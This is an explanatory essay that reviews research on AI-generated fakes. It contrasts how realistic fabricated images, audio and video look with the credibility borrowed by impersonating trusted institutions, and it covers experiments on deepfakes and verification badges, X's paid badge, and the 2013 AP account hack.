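# Impersonating Trusted Institutions and Fabricating Content as Separate AI Risks

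## Two reasons a fake is believed

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person or organisation saying or doing something they never said or did. Much synthetic media is harmless, but fraudsters, propagandists and harassers use the same tools. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of the checks published by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, between January 2025 and March 2026 dealt with confirmed or suspected AI fakes, compared with 8% a year earlier. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) found a lower share across Europe in one month of mid-2026, when 210 of 1,361 fact-checking articles (15%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI.

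People usually explain the danger of such fakes by how real they look. A fake can also succeed because it seems to come from someone the audience already trusts, whether or not it contains anything that looks real. The two explanations are easy to run together, since many well-known fakes have both properties, so it helps to hold the claim constant and vary the rest. Suppose somebody wants the people of a town to believe, falsely, that their tap water is contaminated. The claim could reach them like this:

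- An account that nobody in the town has heard of posts one line of text: the water is contaminated, do not drink it.
- The same unknown account posts the same line with an AI image that passes for a photograph of workers in protective suits at the town's reservoir.
- The line appears with no picture, under the name of the town's water company.
- The line appears under the water company's name, together with the reservoir image.

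The image's effect depends on its realism, meaning how hard it is to tell a fabricated item from a genuine one by looking or listening. The company's name adds borrowed credibility, which is the belief a message gains by seeming to come from a trusted person or institution that did not send it.

An experimenter could measure these effects by showing each version to a different group and asking who believed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% believe the bare text, 12% believe it with the image and 30% believe it under the company's name. The image then adds 7 percentage points and the name adds 25. If the two effects simply add up, 37% should believe the message that has both. A higher figure would mean that the image and name reinforce each other, and a lower one that their effects partly overlap. However, the 7 points don't measure the effect of realism alone, because even a crude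 picture gives a claim some apparent support. Isolating realism requires comparing a convincing fake with an obvious one. Trust in the name also varies from reader to reader, and the water company's logo won't persuade somebody who already distrusts the company.

### The parts of a message

A message has four parts that a deceiver can tamper with. The claim is what the deceiver wants the audience to believe. The artefact is the image, recording or document that supports the claim. The apparent source is whoever the message seems to come from. The path is how the message arrives, including the labels the channel displays, such as an email address, a caller's number or an account name.

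A deception can work even if only its claim is false. The most common kind of misleading picture online pairs genuine footage with a false caption, so that last year's flood abroad is presented as this morning's flood nearby. The person who posts it may do so under their own name. Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) call this context manipulation in *AMMeBa*. Their human raters classified claims from about 135,800 fact checks, and simple methods, especially context manipulation, still made up the majority when data collection ended in November 2023.

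AI has not overturned that order so far. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) classified over 150,000 Community Notes, the corrections that users of the platform X write beneath misleading posts. The notes dated from January 2021 to January 2026 and concerned posts with images or videos. Genuine media with false captions made up 60.2% of the image entries and 75.6% of the video entries, while AI-generated media made up 16.3% and 12.8%. AI-generated media was overrepresented among the most popular posts. Its share of the 1% of image posts with the most engagement was on average 1.56 times its share overall, and for video the figure was 1.25. But the extra engagement came mainly as likes, with relatively few replies and reposts, and a like is weak evidence that anyone believed the picture. A bigger limitation for this section is that the three categories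 (miscaptioned, edited, AI-generated) describe only what happened to the picture, so an AI image from a stranger is counted the same way as one posted under a stolen name.

Other researchers do separate impersonation from fabrication. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, sorted 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They define falsification as presenting invented events, places or objects as real, and impersonation as assuming a real person's identity and acting on that person's behalf. Counterfeit means imitating an original work or brand and passing the copy off as authentic, for instance by using a reputable news site's logo and layout. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found a similar split in 112 fakes from Full Fact's files. Most were either "imposter content", which impersonates an individual or group to misrepresent their views,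 character or actions, or "fabricated content", which shows a scene or event that did not happen. Of the 112, 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought, most often by imitating them in video or audio. That proportion is not a reliable estimate for AI fakes in general, because Full Fact picks the claims it considers worth checking and gives politics high priority. AI's role was also certain in only 33 of the cases.

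### Three ways to borrow a source

A deceiver who wants the water company's credibility can get it by imitation, by spoofing or by account takeover.

Imitation relies on the reader not noticing small differences, and it leaves the company's own systems alone. The deceiver copies the logo, opens an account under a nearly identical name, or registers a lookalike domain (a web or email domain that resembles the real one). The channel displays everything accurately, but the reader mistakes the deceiver's name or address for the company's.

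Spoofing makes an email or call show the company's real address or number although it came from somewhere else. In an account takeover, the deceiver gains control of the company's account and writes from it, so the name, address and posting history are all authentic.

| Deception | Artefact | Apparent source | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image from a stranger's own account | Fabricated | Genuine | Genuine |
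| Real footage, false caption | Genuine | Often genuine | Genuine |
| Imitation of a trusted source | Optional | False | Genuine, but easy to misread |
| Spoofing | Optional | False | False sender details |
| Account takeover | Optional | False | Genuine |
| Cloned voice on a phone call | Fabricated | False | False if the caller also spoofs the number |

Invented experts are a borderline case in this scheme. Marchal and colleagues call the creation of synthetic personas "sockpuppeting." A made-up toxicologist who confirms the contamination relies on the public's trust in toxicologists in general, rather than in any particular one.

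A good voice clone supplies both realism and borrowed credibility, because listeners identify a speaker by the voice. On the phone, the voice is both the fabricated content and the evidence of who is calling. The clone must sound human and also resemble a particular person. Full Fact's files suggest that this resemblance can do much to make a fake believable, even when the pictures add little. In 21 of the 112 items, the suspected AI element was the soundtrack of a video, and the great majority of those videos had only incidental visuals such as slides or muted real footage. Many imitated the voice of Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, and a large group announced charges and restrictions that did not exist, such as airport toilet fees. In some cases the fact-checkers could not establish whether AI or a human impersonator had produced the voice. Either way, the clips depended on a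 recognisable speaker, and AI was probably a cheap way of getting one.

Clips like these also have two apparent sources. The speaker seems to be the prime minister, while the account that posts the clip may openly belong to somebody else. Defences have to consider both, because checking the account doesn't establish who is speaking.

### Layers of deception

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes synthetic deception as a stack of four layers. Content is the generated text, image, audio or video. Identity covers cloned voices, fabricated documents and convincing personas. Interaction is conversation that adapts to the target, as in an automated romance scam. The top layer is institutions such as banks, courts, newsrooms and election offices, whose procedures developed when certain proofs were hard to forge. Ferrara argues that the layers reinforce one another and that realistic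 content is "only the entry point". Identity and interaction add credibility and momentum, and the burden falls on institutions because they have to check things under time pressure. A typical weak spot is an employee who treats recognising a colleague's face or voice as proof of identity.

The order of the stack is open to question. Ferrara puts synthetic content first and says it makes synthetic identity possible, but the one-line notice under the water company's name has a false identity and needs no synthetic content, since a stolen password would be enough to publish it. The paper's cases also cannot show how often each layer causes the harm, because Ferrara chose them for the variety of their mechanisms.

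In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on the moment when someone decides whether to act on a synthetic image. In their framework, the harm depends on the action requested, the authority people attribute to the sender, how fast the image spreads, and what checks take place before anyone acts. In their example, a forged payment screenshot, however flawless, costs money only when an accounting team accepts it as proof of settlement without checking the transaction records.

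Belief in a fake and the harm it could do should therefore be assessed separately. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 of their 112 fakes could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as financial loss, serious abuse or unrest. They judged that the other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people had believed them. Even among items with a million views or more, over half were judged to have little or no potential for harm.

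None of these studies shows how much of the harm that people attribute to synthetic media comes from realism and how much comes from borrowed credibility. The split affects where to focus effort, because a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

### What the defences check

Several defences rely on digital signatures. Suppose the water company wants the public to be able to tell its genuine notices from fakes. It creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everybody. To sign a notice, its software computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. A reader's program then checks whether the file, the signature and the public key match. If they do, somebody who held the private key signed exactly this file.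 NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US standards agency, likens this to notarisation, because the signature shows that the signer attested to the information but doesn't show that the information is true.

But a fraudster can also create a pair of keys and publish the public one as the water company's. Certificates exist to prevent this. A certificate is a file in which a third party, called a certificate authority, states that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or domain, and signs the statement with its own key. Web browsers already rely on certificates. For example, before an authority issued a certificate for the website of C2PA, the industry coalition behind the main open standard for signed media records, it verified that the applicant controlled the site's domain name.

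But anyone can set up a certificate authority and certify themselves, so the checking program also needs a trust list of the issuers whose signatures it accepts. A signature that traces back to an issuer outside the list is untrusted even if it is mathematically valid. C2PA (2025) opens its list to any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets its written requirements. The system still depends on the issuers being reliable. NIST points out that they differ in how much proof of identity they require, and that attackers occasionally compromise one and can then issue valid certificates under false names.

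Detection means working out whether AI made or altered an artefact. Some of the evidence is in the file itself. Full Fact's checkers found visual or audible glitches in 68 of the 112 cases and watermarks in 36. They also used evidence from outside the file, relying partly on the absence of credible corroboration in 60 cases and on testimony from the person or company concerned, or another interested party, in 32. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the automatic detectors they tested got steadily worse at separating synthetic from authentic images as the generators improved. Image detectors are no use against a typed sentence under a stolen name.

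A camera, an editing program or a publisher can attach a provenance record to a file, showing where it came from and how it has changed. The record can help back up an honest sender, but a missing record doesn't show that a file is fake, since many genuine files have none. A valid record doesn't establish that the content is true either, as C2PA itself makes clear. Genuine footage with a false caption could have a valid record, although a date or place in the record might show that the caption is false.

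Sender authentication is a set of technical checks that an email or call really comes from the domain or number it displays. These checks target spoofing, so a message from a lookalike domain can pass them because it really does come from that domain. Account verification is a separate process. Platforms usually show it with a badge beside the account name, though the badge may not rest on an identity check. Even a careful check establishes only who held the account at the time. An intruder who takes over a water company's account can post from its real address with its badge still in place. A stranger who openly posts a cloned video of the company's director from their own account has not falsified anything that either check examines.

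## What experiments show about realism and about source

Researchers have run most parts of the water-company test, though separately. In deepfake studies, they usually keep the speaker the same and change how the message looks or sounds, while in social media studies they usually keep the message the same and change the publisher's name or the badge beside the account. Nearly all of them recruit adults online and assign the versions at random. Many also preregister, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data so that they can't search for a flattering result afterwards.

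### Video against text

The worry about realism rests largely on the realism heuristic, people's tendency to trust sound and pictures more than text because they resemble the world more closely. The heuristic does seem to apply to real events. According to *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that people more readily believed an event had happened when they saw a video of it than when they read a description. But people can believe that a politician gave a speech without agreeing with it, and the video was barely more persuasive than the text.

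The advantage of video is harder to find when the event is fabricated. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared new deepfakes, made with industry partners and a professional actor, with equivalent false stories in text and audio. The deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that an invented scandal had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, but the other formats were just as convincing. A blog summary, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, gives the rates as 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. The fake video also lowered people's opinion of its target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, but only about as much as the other fakes did and no more than an ordinary attack advert.

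Groh and colleagues tested whether people could tell real speeches from invented ones, and whether seeing and hearing the speaker helped. They used 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them genuine. In their first preregistered experiment, 501 people received each speech in a randomly chosen format and rated how confident they were that it was fabricated. Participants knew that half were fake and learned the answer after each one. Their accuracy was 57% on transcripts, 64% on silent video, 81% on audio and 86% on video with sound, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 41,313 people, who found the experiment through search engines or the news, ranked the same way across formats but scored only 43% on transcripts.

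So the added audio and video helped people catch the fakes. One reason is that people reading a transcript can judge only whether the politician would say such a thing. People watching a video can also judge the voice, lips and timing, and in these fakes at least one of those was often slightly off.

Better voices made the fakes harder to detect and narrowed the advantage of video over text. The first fakes used voice actors. In a second experiment, with 302 people, Groh and colleagues added versions voiced by a text-to-speech program tuned on the presidents' own voices. Participants correctly identified 83% of the voice-actor fakes but 72% of the text-to-speech ones. The third experiment used only text-to-speech fakes, and its 1,006 participants had no feedback and didn't know how many fakes to expect. Accuracy was 58% on transcripts, 65% on audio and 74% on video with sound. The advantage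 of video over text had fallen from nearly 30 percentage points to about 15, although the lack of feedback may account for some of the drop. It mattered little whether fakes made up 20% or 80% of the speeches.

These participants were all looking for fakes, which people scrolling through a feed generally aren't. Groh and colleagues therefore asked another 200 people only what came to mind after each clip or quotation. Their answers suggested suspicion for 32% of the deepfake videos, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts, which are the cheapest to make. For genuine speeches the rates were between 5% and 9%. People who expressed no suspicion didn't necessarily believe the speech was real.

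In the remaining experiment, 206 people watched or listened to genuine speeches, in either the president's own voice or a voice actor's, and said whose voice they thought it was. Half the voices were the actor's, and the footage was authentic, so it had no visual flaws. Participants attributed 55% of the audio clips to the actor but only 45% of the videos. Authentic footage therefore made a voice seem more authentic, whether it was or not. This is the realism heuristic again, and it suggests that video helps people detect fakes only when the fakes have visible faults.

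### Flaws, plausibility and doubt

In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such faults reduce a video's credibility when no trusted name is involved. They filmed an educational talk about viruses with an unknown presenter, so that the speaker's reputation couldn't affect the ratings. In three preregistered experiments, 333, 355 and 365 Americans rated the talk's credibility from 1 to 7.

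In the first experiment, a ghostly duplicate laid over the picture lowered the average credibility rating from 6.2 to 5.8. In the second, a fainter ghost, an echo and a one-second sound delay did not significantly lower credibility compared with the clean video. In the third, an AI-generated face or voice alone made no significant difference, but the two together lowered the rating from 6.18 to 5.64. The effect size was a rank-biserial correlation of 0.24, which means that in random pairs of viewers, one from each group, the viewer of the real recording would give the higher rating 24 percentage points more often than the lower one.

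Viewers rated the fake only modestly lower than the real recording, even though 54% of those who saw the fake believed it had been digitally altered. Its ratings may have stayed high because the lesson about viruses was uncontroversial and the fake presenter said what the real one had said. Viewers also had trouble recognizing unaltered footage. Of those who watched the real recording, 14% thought it had been altered and 39% didn't know.

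A credibility rating can also miss an effect on belief. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post had a genuine interview clip with an accurate caption. The other three claimed that she welcomed mainly Christian refugees. As evidence, one used the same clip with a false caption, another used a clip edited together with sound from other interviews, and the third used a deepfake in which she said it outright.

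Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four. It scored roughly one point below the genuine post on a 7-point scale (Cohen's d = 0.63, a medium-sized difference, where d expresses the gap in units of the spread between individuals). Yet people who saw the deepfake agreed more strongly that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees than people who saw the genuine post, averaging 4.01 against 3.47 out of 7 (d = 0.30). Those who saw the edited clip averaged 4.25, which was not significantly different from the deepfake. Only the deepfake lowered ratings of her integrity, from 4.06 to 3.54. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether the credibility ratings explained the false belief and found no significant link. The fakes had no effect on belief in three other false statements about the EU and refugees.

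A deepfake can leave some viewers unsure whether it is real. In an experiment that Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick summarise for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, 2,005 people in the UK watched a well-known 2018 deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. One group saw a four-second excerpt, another saw 26 seconds, and a third saw the whole video, which reveals that the actor Jordan Peele was doing the voice. People who saw an excerpt were no more likely than those who saw the whole video to believe that Obama had really insulted Trump. But 36% of those who saw an excerpt were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The video had already circulated widely, so some participants may have recognised it, and the insult was out of character for Obama.

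People are much more likely to accept a deepfake as authentic when the words fit the speaker. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025), 601 Americans watched either a genuine video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, or one of three deepfakes built on the same footage. In one deepfake, Pelosi called for the parties to come closer together, which resembles things she has said. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. The researchers asked viewers for their thoughts without mentioning truth or fakery. Nearly 70% accepted the plausible deepfake as authentic, but only 38.5% accepted the implausible ones.

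About 42% of those who doubted an implausible deepfake mentioned signs of manipulation, such as lips that didn't match the words, compared with 16% of those who doubted the plausible one. The same specialist had made all the fakes from the same footage, so viewers seem to have looked harder for faults, or imagined more of them, once the words struck them as wrong. Many people who doubted the plausible deepfake accepted that Pelosi had said the words but thought she was being insincere. Using a well-known name therefore both helps and limits a faker, because the audience already has expectations about what that person would say.

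One can't read much about today's fakes off the publication dates of these studies, since the tools are often several years older.

| Experiment | How the fakes were made | Age of the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccari and Chadwick | Altered video of Obama with an actor's voice | 2018 |
| Barari and colleagues | Custom deepfakes using a professional actor | 2021 or earlier |
| Hameleers and colleagues | Custom deepfakes by a visual effects specialist | In use by July 2022 |
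| Groh and colleagues | Lip-syncing and face software, with voice actors and later text-to-speech | Improved in 2023 |
| Weikmann and colleagues | A smartphone app for the lips and a human voice imitator | In use by April 2023 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | A face animated at 256 by 256 pixels and a cloned voice | 2023 |

Even the 2026 paper used 2023 technology. Newer, better fakes probably remove most of the credibility penalty. Weikmann and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic videos. The findings on flaws are therefore a poor guide to current fakes. The findings on real video are more useful, because a perfect fake should have about the same effect as a genuine recording. If so, Wittenberg and colleagues' result gives a rough upper limit on that effect. The fake would leave more people believing that the event happened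 than a written report would, but it would be only slightly more persuasive.

### Publisher names and badges

Drawing attention to a headline's source seems to have little effect on whether people believe it, so borrowed credibility may be less powerful than many people assume. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 2,217 Americans real headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Some participants saw the publisher's web domain in small grey text, as in an ordinary post, while others saw a banner with the publisher's logo or no publisher at all. These changes had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or on whether they meant to share them. Across the whole series of experiments, which involved nearly 7,000 people, Dias and colleagues concluded that making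 publishers more visible was ineffective and perhaps counterproductive.

Badges have done no better in most tests. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) showed 748 people a mock tweet with or without Twitter's badge and found no effect. They repeated the experiment a year later with 2,041 people to check the result. Each participant in the second study saw one tweet, either a restaurant review, a warning about bacteria in soda fountains, a claim about coffee and heart disease, or a forecast of higher grocery bills. The researchers asked whether the tweet would change what the person did, not whether the tweet was credible. For example, they asked about eating at the restaurant or drinking less coffee.

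Of those who saw the badge, 53.1% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw none. The odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), meaning that the badge raised the odds of a stronger response by an estimated 7%. The top of that range would raise the 51.2% to about 58%, so a modest effect is still possible, but a large one isn't.

The experiment also varied the account's claim to authority. The coffee warning came from either "Mark Shields" or "Mark Shields, MD", and the grocery forecast from either a trade association or "The Grocery Couple". Neither change made a significant difference, but the tweet's topic did. When participants explained their decisions, 70.7% gave the content as the most important factor and 1.4% mentioned the badge.

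Other researchers have reached similar results with real posts. Neely and Witkowski (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*, took two posts about vaccines by medical experts on X, edited the badge out of one copy of each, and showed them to 534 social media users in Florida. The badge affected neither the perceived accuracy of the posts nor people's willingness to repost them or follow the expert. Politics mattered far more. Registered Republicans had about a sixth of the odds of judging a post about measles vaccines accurate. They also quote an earlier experiment by Edgerly and Vraga, who found that people paid the badge little attention even when they knew almost nothing else about the account.

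In an earlier survey by Morris and colleagues, people asked in general terms said that badges matter. Vaidya and colleagues checked this against behaviour and found that it did not match. This mismatch is a reason to distrust surveys in which people describe their own habits of checking sources.

### Why the source might matter so little

Several explanations could reconcile these results with the idea that impersonating a trusted source helps deceivers. The simplest is that people overlook badges, but this can't fully explain the results. Only 57.1% of Vaidya and colleagues' participants could say, with at least some confidence, whether they had seen a badge. Those who remembered correctly were no more influenced than the rest.

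The choice of names is probably more important. Vaidya and colleagues invented the accounts so that participants would have no opinion of them. A badge beside "The Food Critic" confirms the account's identity, but readers have never heard of the Food Critic, so the name gives the account no added credibility. The result shows that people don't take a badge as proof that the content is true, but it doesn't measure how much a fraudster gains by using the name of someone's own bank or water company.

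Dias and colleagues avoided that problem by using real headlines and real publishers, and they still found no effect. The publisher's name may have been redundant. Reputable publishers mostly run plausible headlines and disreputable ones often run wild ones, so readers who judge the headline already have most of the information the name would add. If so, impersonation could still have an effect, because it puts a false claim under a reputable name. Experiments that pair real headlines with their real publishers include few such cases, if any. A proper test would attribute the same headline to both trusted and distrusted publishers.

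Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no label. A second saw how Ground News, a service that classifies news outlets by political leaning, had classified the coverage, and a third saw the same classifications reversed. A fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict on whether each headline was accurate.

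A label that matched the reader's politics made the headline more believable, and this advantage weakened or reversed when the researchers swapped the labels. This shows that readers used the labels, but how they used them depended on their politics. Conservatives in particular gave the Ground News labels less weight, while ChatGPT's verdicts had a similar effect across the political spectrum. Likes, shares and comments made no significant difference to perceived accuracy.

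The paper's title slightly overstates its results, since Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings a little more than ChatGPT's did on average. ChatGPT also had one unfair advantage, because it judged the particular headline while Ground News described only its political slant. The useful finding about borrowed credibility is that a source can have a large effect on people who trust it and a small or negative effect on those who don't, so the effects can cancel out in an average.

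Another possibility is that people consult the source only when the claim is surprising or when they can't judge it from the content. The Pelosi experiment partly supports this, since implausible words made viewers more suspicious, but it didn't test whether a stronger sign of authenticity would have reassured them. In the most relevant study, *I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta*, Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024) showed 1,600 American adults two contradictory posts, gave a badge to one of them at random, and asked which was more likely to be correct.

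This time the badge had some effect. The badged post was judged more likely to be correct by 43.9% of participants and the other post by 24.1%, while 32.1% thought it could be either. Younger people were more likely to favour the badged post, with about 52% of under-30s doing so compared with 24% of over-70s.

The effect also depended on the subject. In one pair of posts, two doctors with different names disagreed about coffee and an invented disease. In the other, "Sherling Police Dept." and "Sherling Police Department" disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat downtown. The odds of a stronger preference for the badged post were 1.56 times as high for the police pair as for the doctors (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.87). Powers and colleagues don't settle why, since the topics also differ in urgency. One possible explanation is that two real doctors can disagree, while two accounts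 claiming to be the same police department almost certainly include an impostor, and the badge is evidence about which one it is. If so, a source cue changes belief most when the sender's identity is in doubt.

After the first question, the researchers asked participants to define verification and gave them a mock policy for awarding badges. The proportion favouring the badged post rose to about three quarters. Part of the rise must have come from the researchers drawing attention to the badge, so Powers and colleagues didn't treat the before-and-after difference as a measure of the policy's effect. They point out that an impostor could also draw attention to their own badge.

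### What people think a paid badge means

Twitter, now X, once gave its blue check badge only to notable accounts that had proved their identity, but since late 2022 anyone has been able to buy one. NewsGuard's *Most Americans Put Misplaced Trust in X's Blue Check Verification System* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 60% of X users didn't know that the badge essentially shows that the holder pays. A quarter of respondents thought it meant that the account was authentic, and 16% thought it signalled greater credibility.

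Powers and colleagues asked people to define verification in their own words. Of those asked about Twitter, 56.0% mentioned payment and 25.1% said that the platform confirmed identities. Of those asked about Facebook, which had also begun to sell badges but still required an identity document, 54.2% said that it confirmed identities and only 10.4% mentioned payment. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) reported an earlier survey of 299 American adults, most of whom still assumed that Twitter checked identities. Awareness had probably improved somewhat between the two surveys, although they aren't directly comparable.

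Under 4% of Powers and colleagues' participants said that a badge marked a reliable source of information. NewsGuard's figure of 16% is higher, perhaps because its respondents chose from a list that included credibility. Research at the University of Maine found that consumers connected verification with celebrity more than with credibility. These findings fit the badge experiments. Few people think that a badge means a post is true, but a substantial minority think that it proves who is posting, which is enough to help an impersonator.

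People seem to use a badge to judge posts even when they know it is for sale. Before the researchers explained any policy, participants favoured the badged post about equally often in the Twitter layout (43.8%) and the Facebook layout (44.0%), although they held quite different beliefs about how each platform awarded its badges. Under the mock policies, requiring government identification raised the share favouring the badged post from 72.0% to 78.0%, and limiting badges to notable accounts raised it from 69.3% to 80.8%. Charging a fee annoyed people but did not significantly affect how they judged the posts.

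### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies realism and source together. The fourth experiment by Groh and colleagues comes closest on realism, because it combines real footage with real and imitated voices, but the speaker is always supposed to be the president. Vaidya and colleagues combined badges with claims to authority, but their tweets had no fabricated image or recording. The political deepfakes are also limited as evidence about trusted sources. Someone who believes that Warren or Pelosi said something scandalous has accepted a story about her, whereas a town that believes its water company accepts a claim because the company vouched for it.

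A direct test would use the four versions of the contamination notice, with a real water company that participants know and a convincing image made with current tools. With the invented figures from before, around 250 people per version would be enough to detect the image's 7-point effect four times out of five. Detecting whether the name and image reinforce each other would take a much larger sample. If together they convince 42% of people, instead of the 37% predicted by adding their separate effects, detecting that 5-point difference with the same reliability would take about 1,900 people per version. The total of 7,600 is more than the number in all five of Groh and colleagues' preregistered experiments combined.

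Impersonating a real institution in an experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it could leave participants with a false belief about the institution or let the fake spread beyond the study. Both Vaidya et al. and Powers et al. used fictional names, mainly to keep participants' prior opinions from affecting the results. This makes the experiments cleaner but removes the trust that an impersonator exploits. Weikmann et al. did use a real politician, with an ethics review, a long debriefing and precautions against the video's spread.

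### What ratings of belief leave out

An opinion in a questionnaire costs the participant nothing, and what people do about a message can part company with what they believe.

Sharing is the best-studied case. Groh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people could tell false headlines from true ones but shared the false ones anyway because they weren't thinking about accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which considering whether to share a story made people worse at judging whether it was true. Hoq and colleagues found that Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy the most, while ChatGPT's verdicts raised willingness to share the most. *Content matters* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2024) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 334 people, in which deepfakes carrying disinformation lowered the credibility of news but increased overall engagement with it. None of these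 researchers observed people sharing posts with their friends under their own names.

Trading can be rational even when belief is weak. Suppose the water company is listed on the stock exchange and a shareholder sees the contamination notice. The shares would fall 10% if the notice were true, and selling now and buying back later would cost 0.2%. If the price hasn't already dropped, selling pays whenever the chance that the notice is true exceeds 0.2/10, or 2%. The shareholder could therefore give the notice the lowest possible credibility score and still sell. A fake can trigger such selling by raising the probability that fast-acting traders assign to a claim from, say, 1% to 3%. A 7-point scale can't record that change, so the experiments can't show whether a convincing image or a trusted name contributes more to it.

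In payment fraud, the effect on the average person matters less than the effect on the few who are most susceptible, because a fraudster who contacts many thousands of people may need only a handful to pay. If a cloned voice raised the proportion who pay from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would triple the takings. Yet an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would produce, on average, one victim in one group and three in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For the same reason, the null results for badges and publisher names rule out large average effects but provide very little evidence about the most susceptible people. Fraud also tends to involve a conversation in which the deceiver answers objections and adds urgency, while nearly every experiment here shows participants a post or clip and asks for a judgement straight afterwards.

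## Verification badges and hijacked accounts

Outside the experiments, four false posts on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, moved market prices or were blamed for moving them. In 2013, hackers posted from the genuine account of the news agency Associated Press (AP). In November 2022, someone posted as the drug company Eli Lilly. In May 2023, an image that was probably AI-generated seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. In January 2024, hackers used the genuine account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Some of these accounts had a badge because Twitter knew who ran them, while others had bought one, so it matters what the badge meant at the time.

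### What the badge certified

Twitter launched its "Verified Account" status in June 2009 to deal with people impersonating celebrities. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against X under the EU's Digital Services Act, applicants had to confirm their identity, the authenticity of the account and their "notability". Twitter checked that the person or organisation named on the account was behind it. The badge did not mean that the named person or organisation had written each post, or that the posts were true.

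The old verification system had faults. X pointed out to the Commission that Twitter paused verification in November 2017 because the badge was causing confusion. In May 2021, Twitter tried to open verification to ordinary users but stopped after heavy demand and after verifying some fake accounts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and on 9 November the badge became part of a subscription costing $7.99 a month. Within two days, badged accounts were impersonating Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James, Eli Lilly and the games company Valve. Twitter suspended sales, then resumed them on 12 December for accounts at least 90 days old with a confirmed phone number. From April 2023, accounts with the old badge lost it unless they subscribed.

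The Commission concluded that the new badge means only that the account has a verifiable phone number and a credit card, and that X hasn't caught it impersonating anyone. Accounts no longer have to be "authentic", only "non-deceptive". Someone posting as "Anonymous Joe" couldn't have had the old badge but can have the new one, and the Commission cites a badged account called EcomDonaldDuck as an example. Fortune (2024) reported that X had begun giving the badge free to accounts with more than 2,500 paying subscribers among their followers, so it doesn't always show that the holder pays.

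Musk argued that charging for badges makes fake accounts more expensive to run. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that this could work against some kinds of spam, but that eight dollars is trivial to a government running a manipulation campaign. It is also trivial to a fraudster who expects to take thousands from a victim. The Commission also cites *Account Verification on Social Media*, which analysed 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies became more likely to gain a badge after the change.

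Subscribers also get more reach. In December 2022, Twitter announced that it would rank them higher in search, mentions and replies, and since October 2023 each more expensive tier has given replies a larger boost. Accounts with the old badge also drew more attention than most, but mainly because their owners were well known. A subscriber's reply can now appear near the top of a discussion without a label showing that payment helped put it there. In July 2023, France's campaign finance regulator barred candidates from using the boost in the six months before an election because it considered the boost a form of undisclosed advertising.

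The badge and the ranking together could be particularly useful to somebody impersonating a customer service department. In one case in the Commission's file, a fake, badged account posing as a travel company tried to defraud a customer who had complained on X about a missing refund. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, argues that scammers can get this credibility and reach from $3 a month. That price is probably too low to include the badge, since X offers reply priority in its cheapest tier but the badge only from the middle tier up.

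### Two posts without a fabricated picture

At 1:07 pm in New York on 23 April 2013, AP's main account falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Hackers had got into the account after sending AP staff a phishing email designed to trick them into giving up a password. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 140 points, or 1%, in roughly three minutes. It recovered a few minutes later, as AP staff denied the report through other channels.

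The post almost certainly caused the fall. Prices across the market dropped almost immediately and recovered once the report turned out to be false. It is less clear how much of the selling came from people and how much from programs that trade automatically on headlines. Anyone who checked the account's name, badge and history would have found nothing wrong, because all three were AP's.

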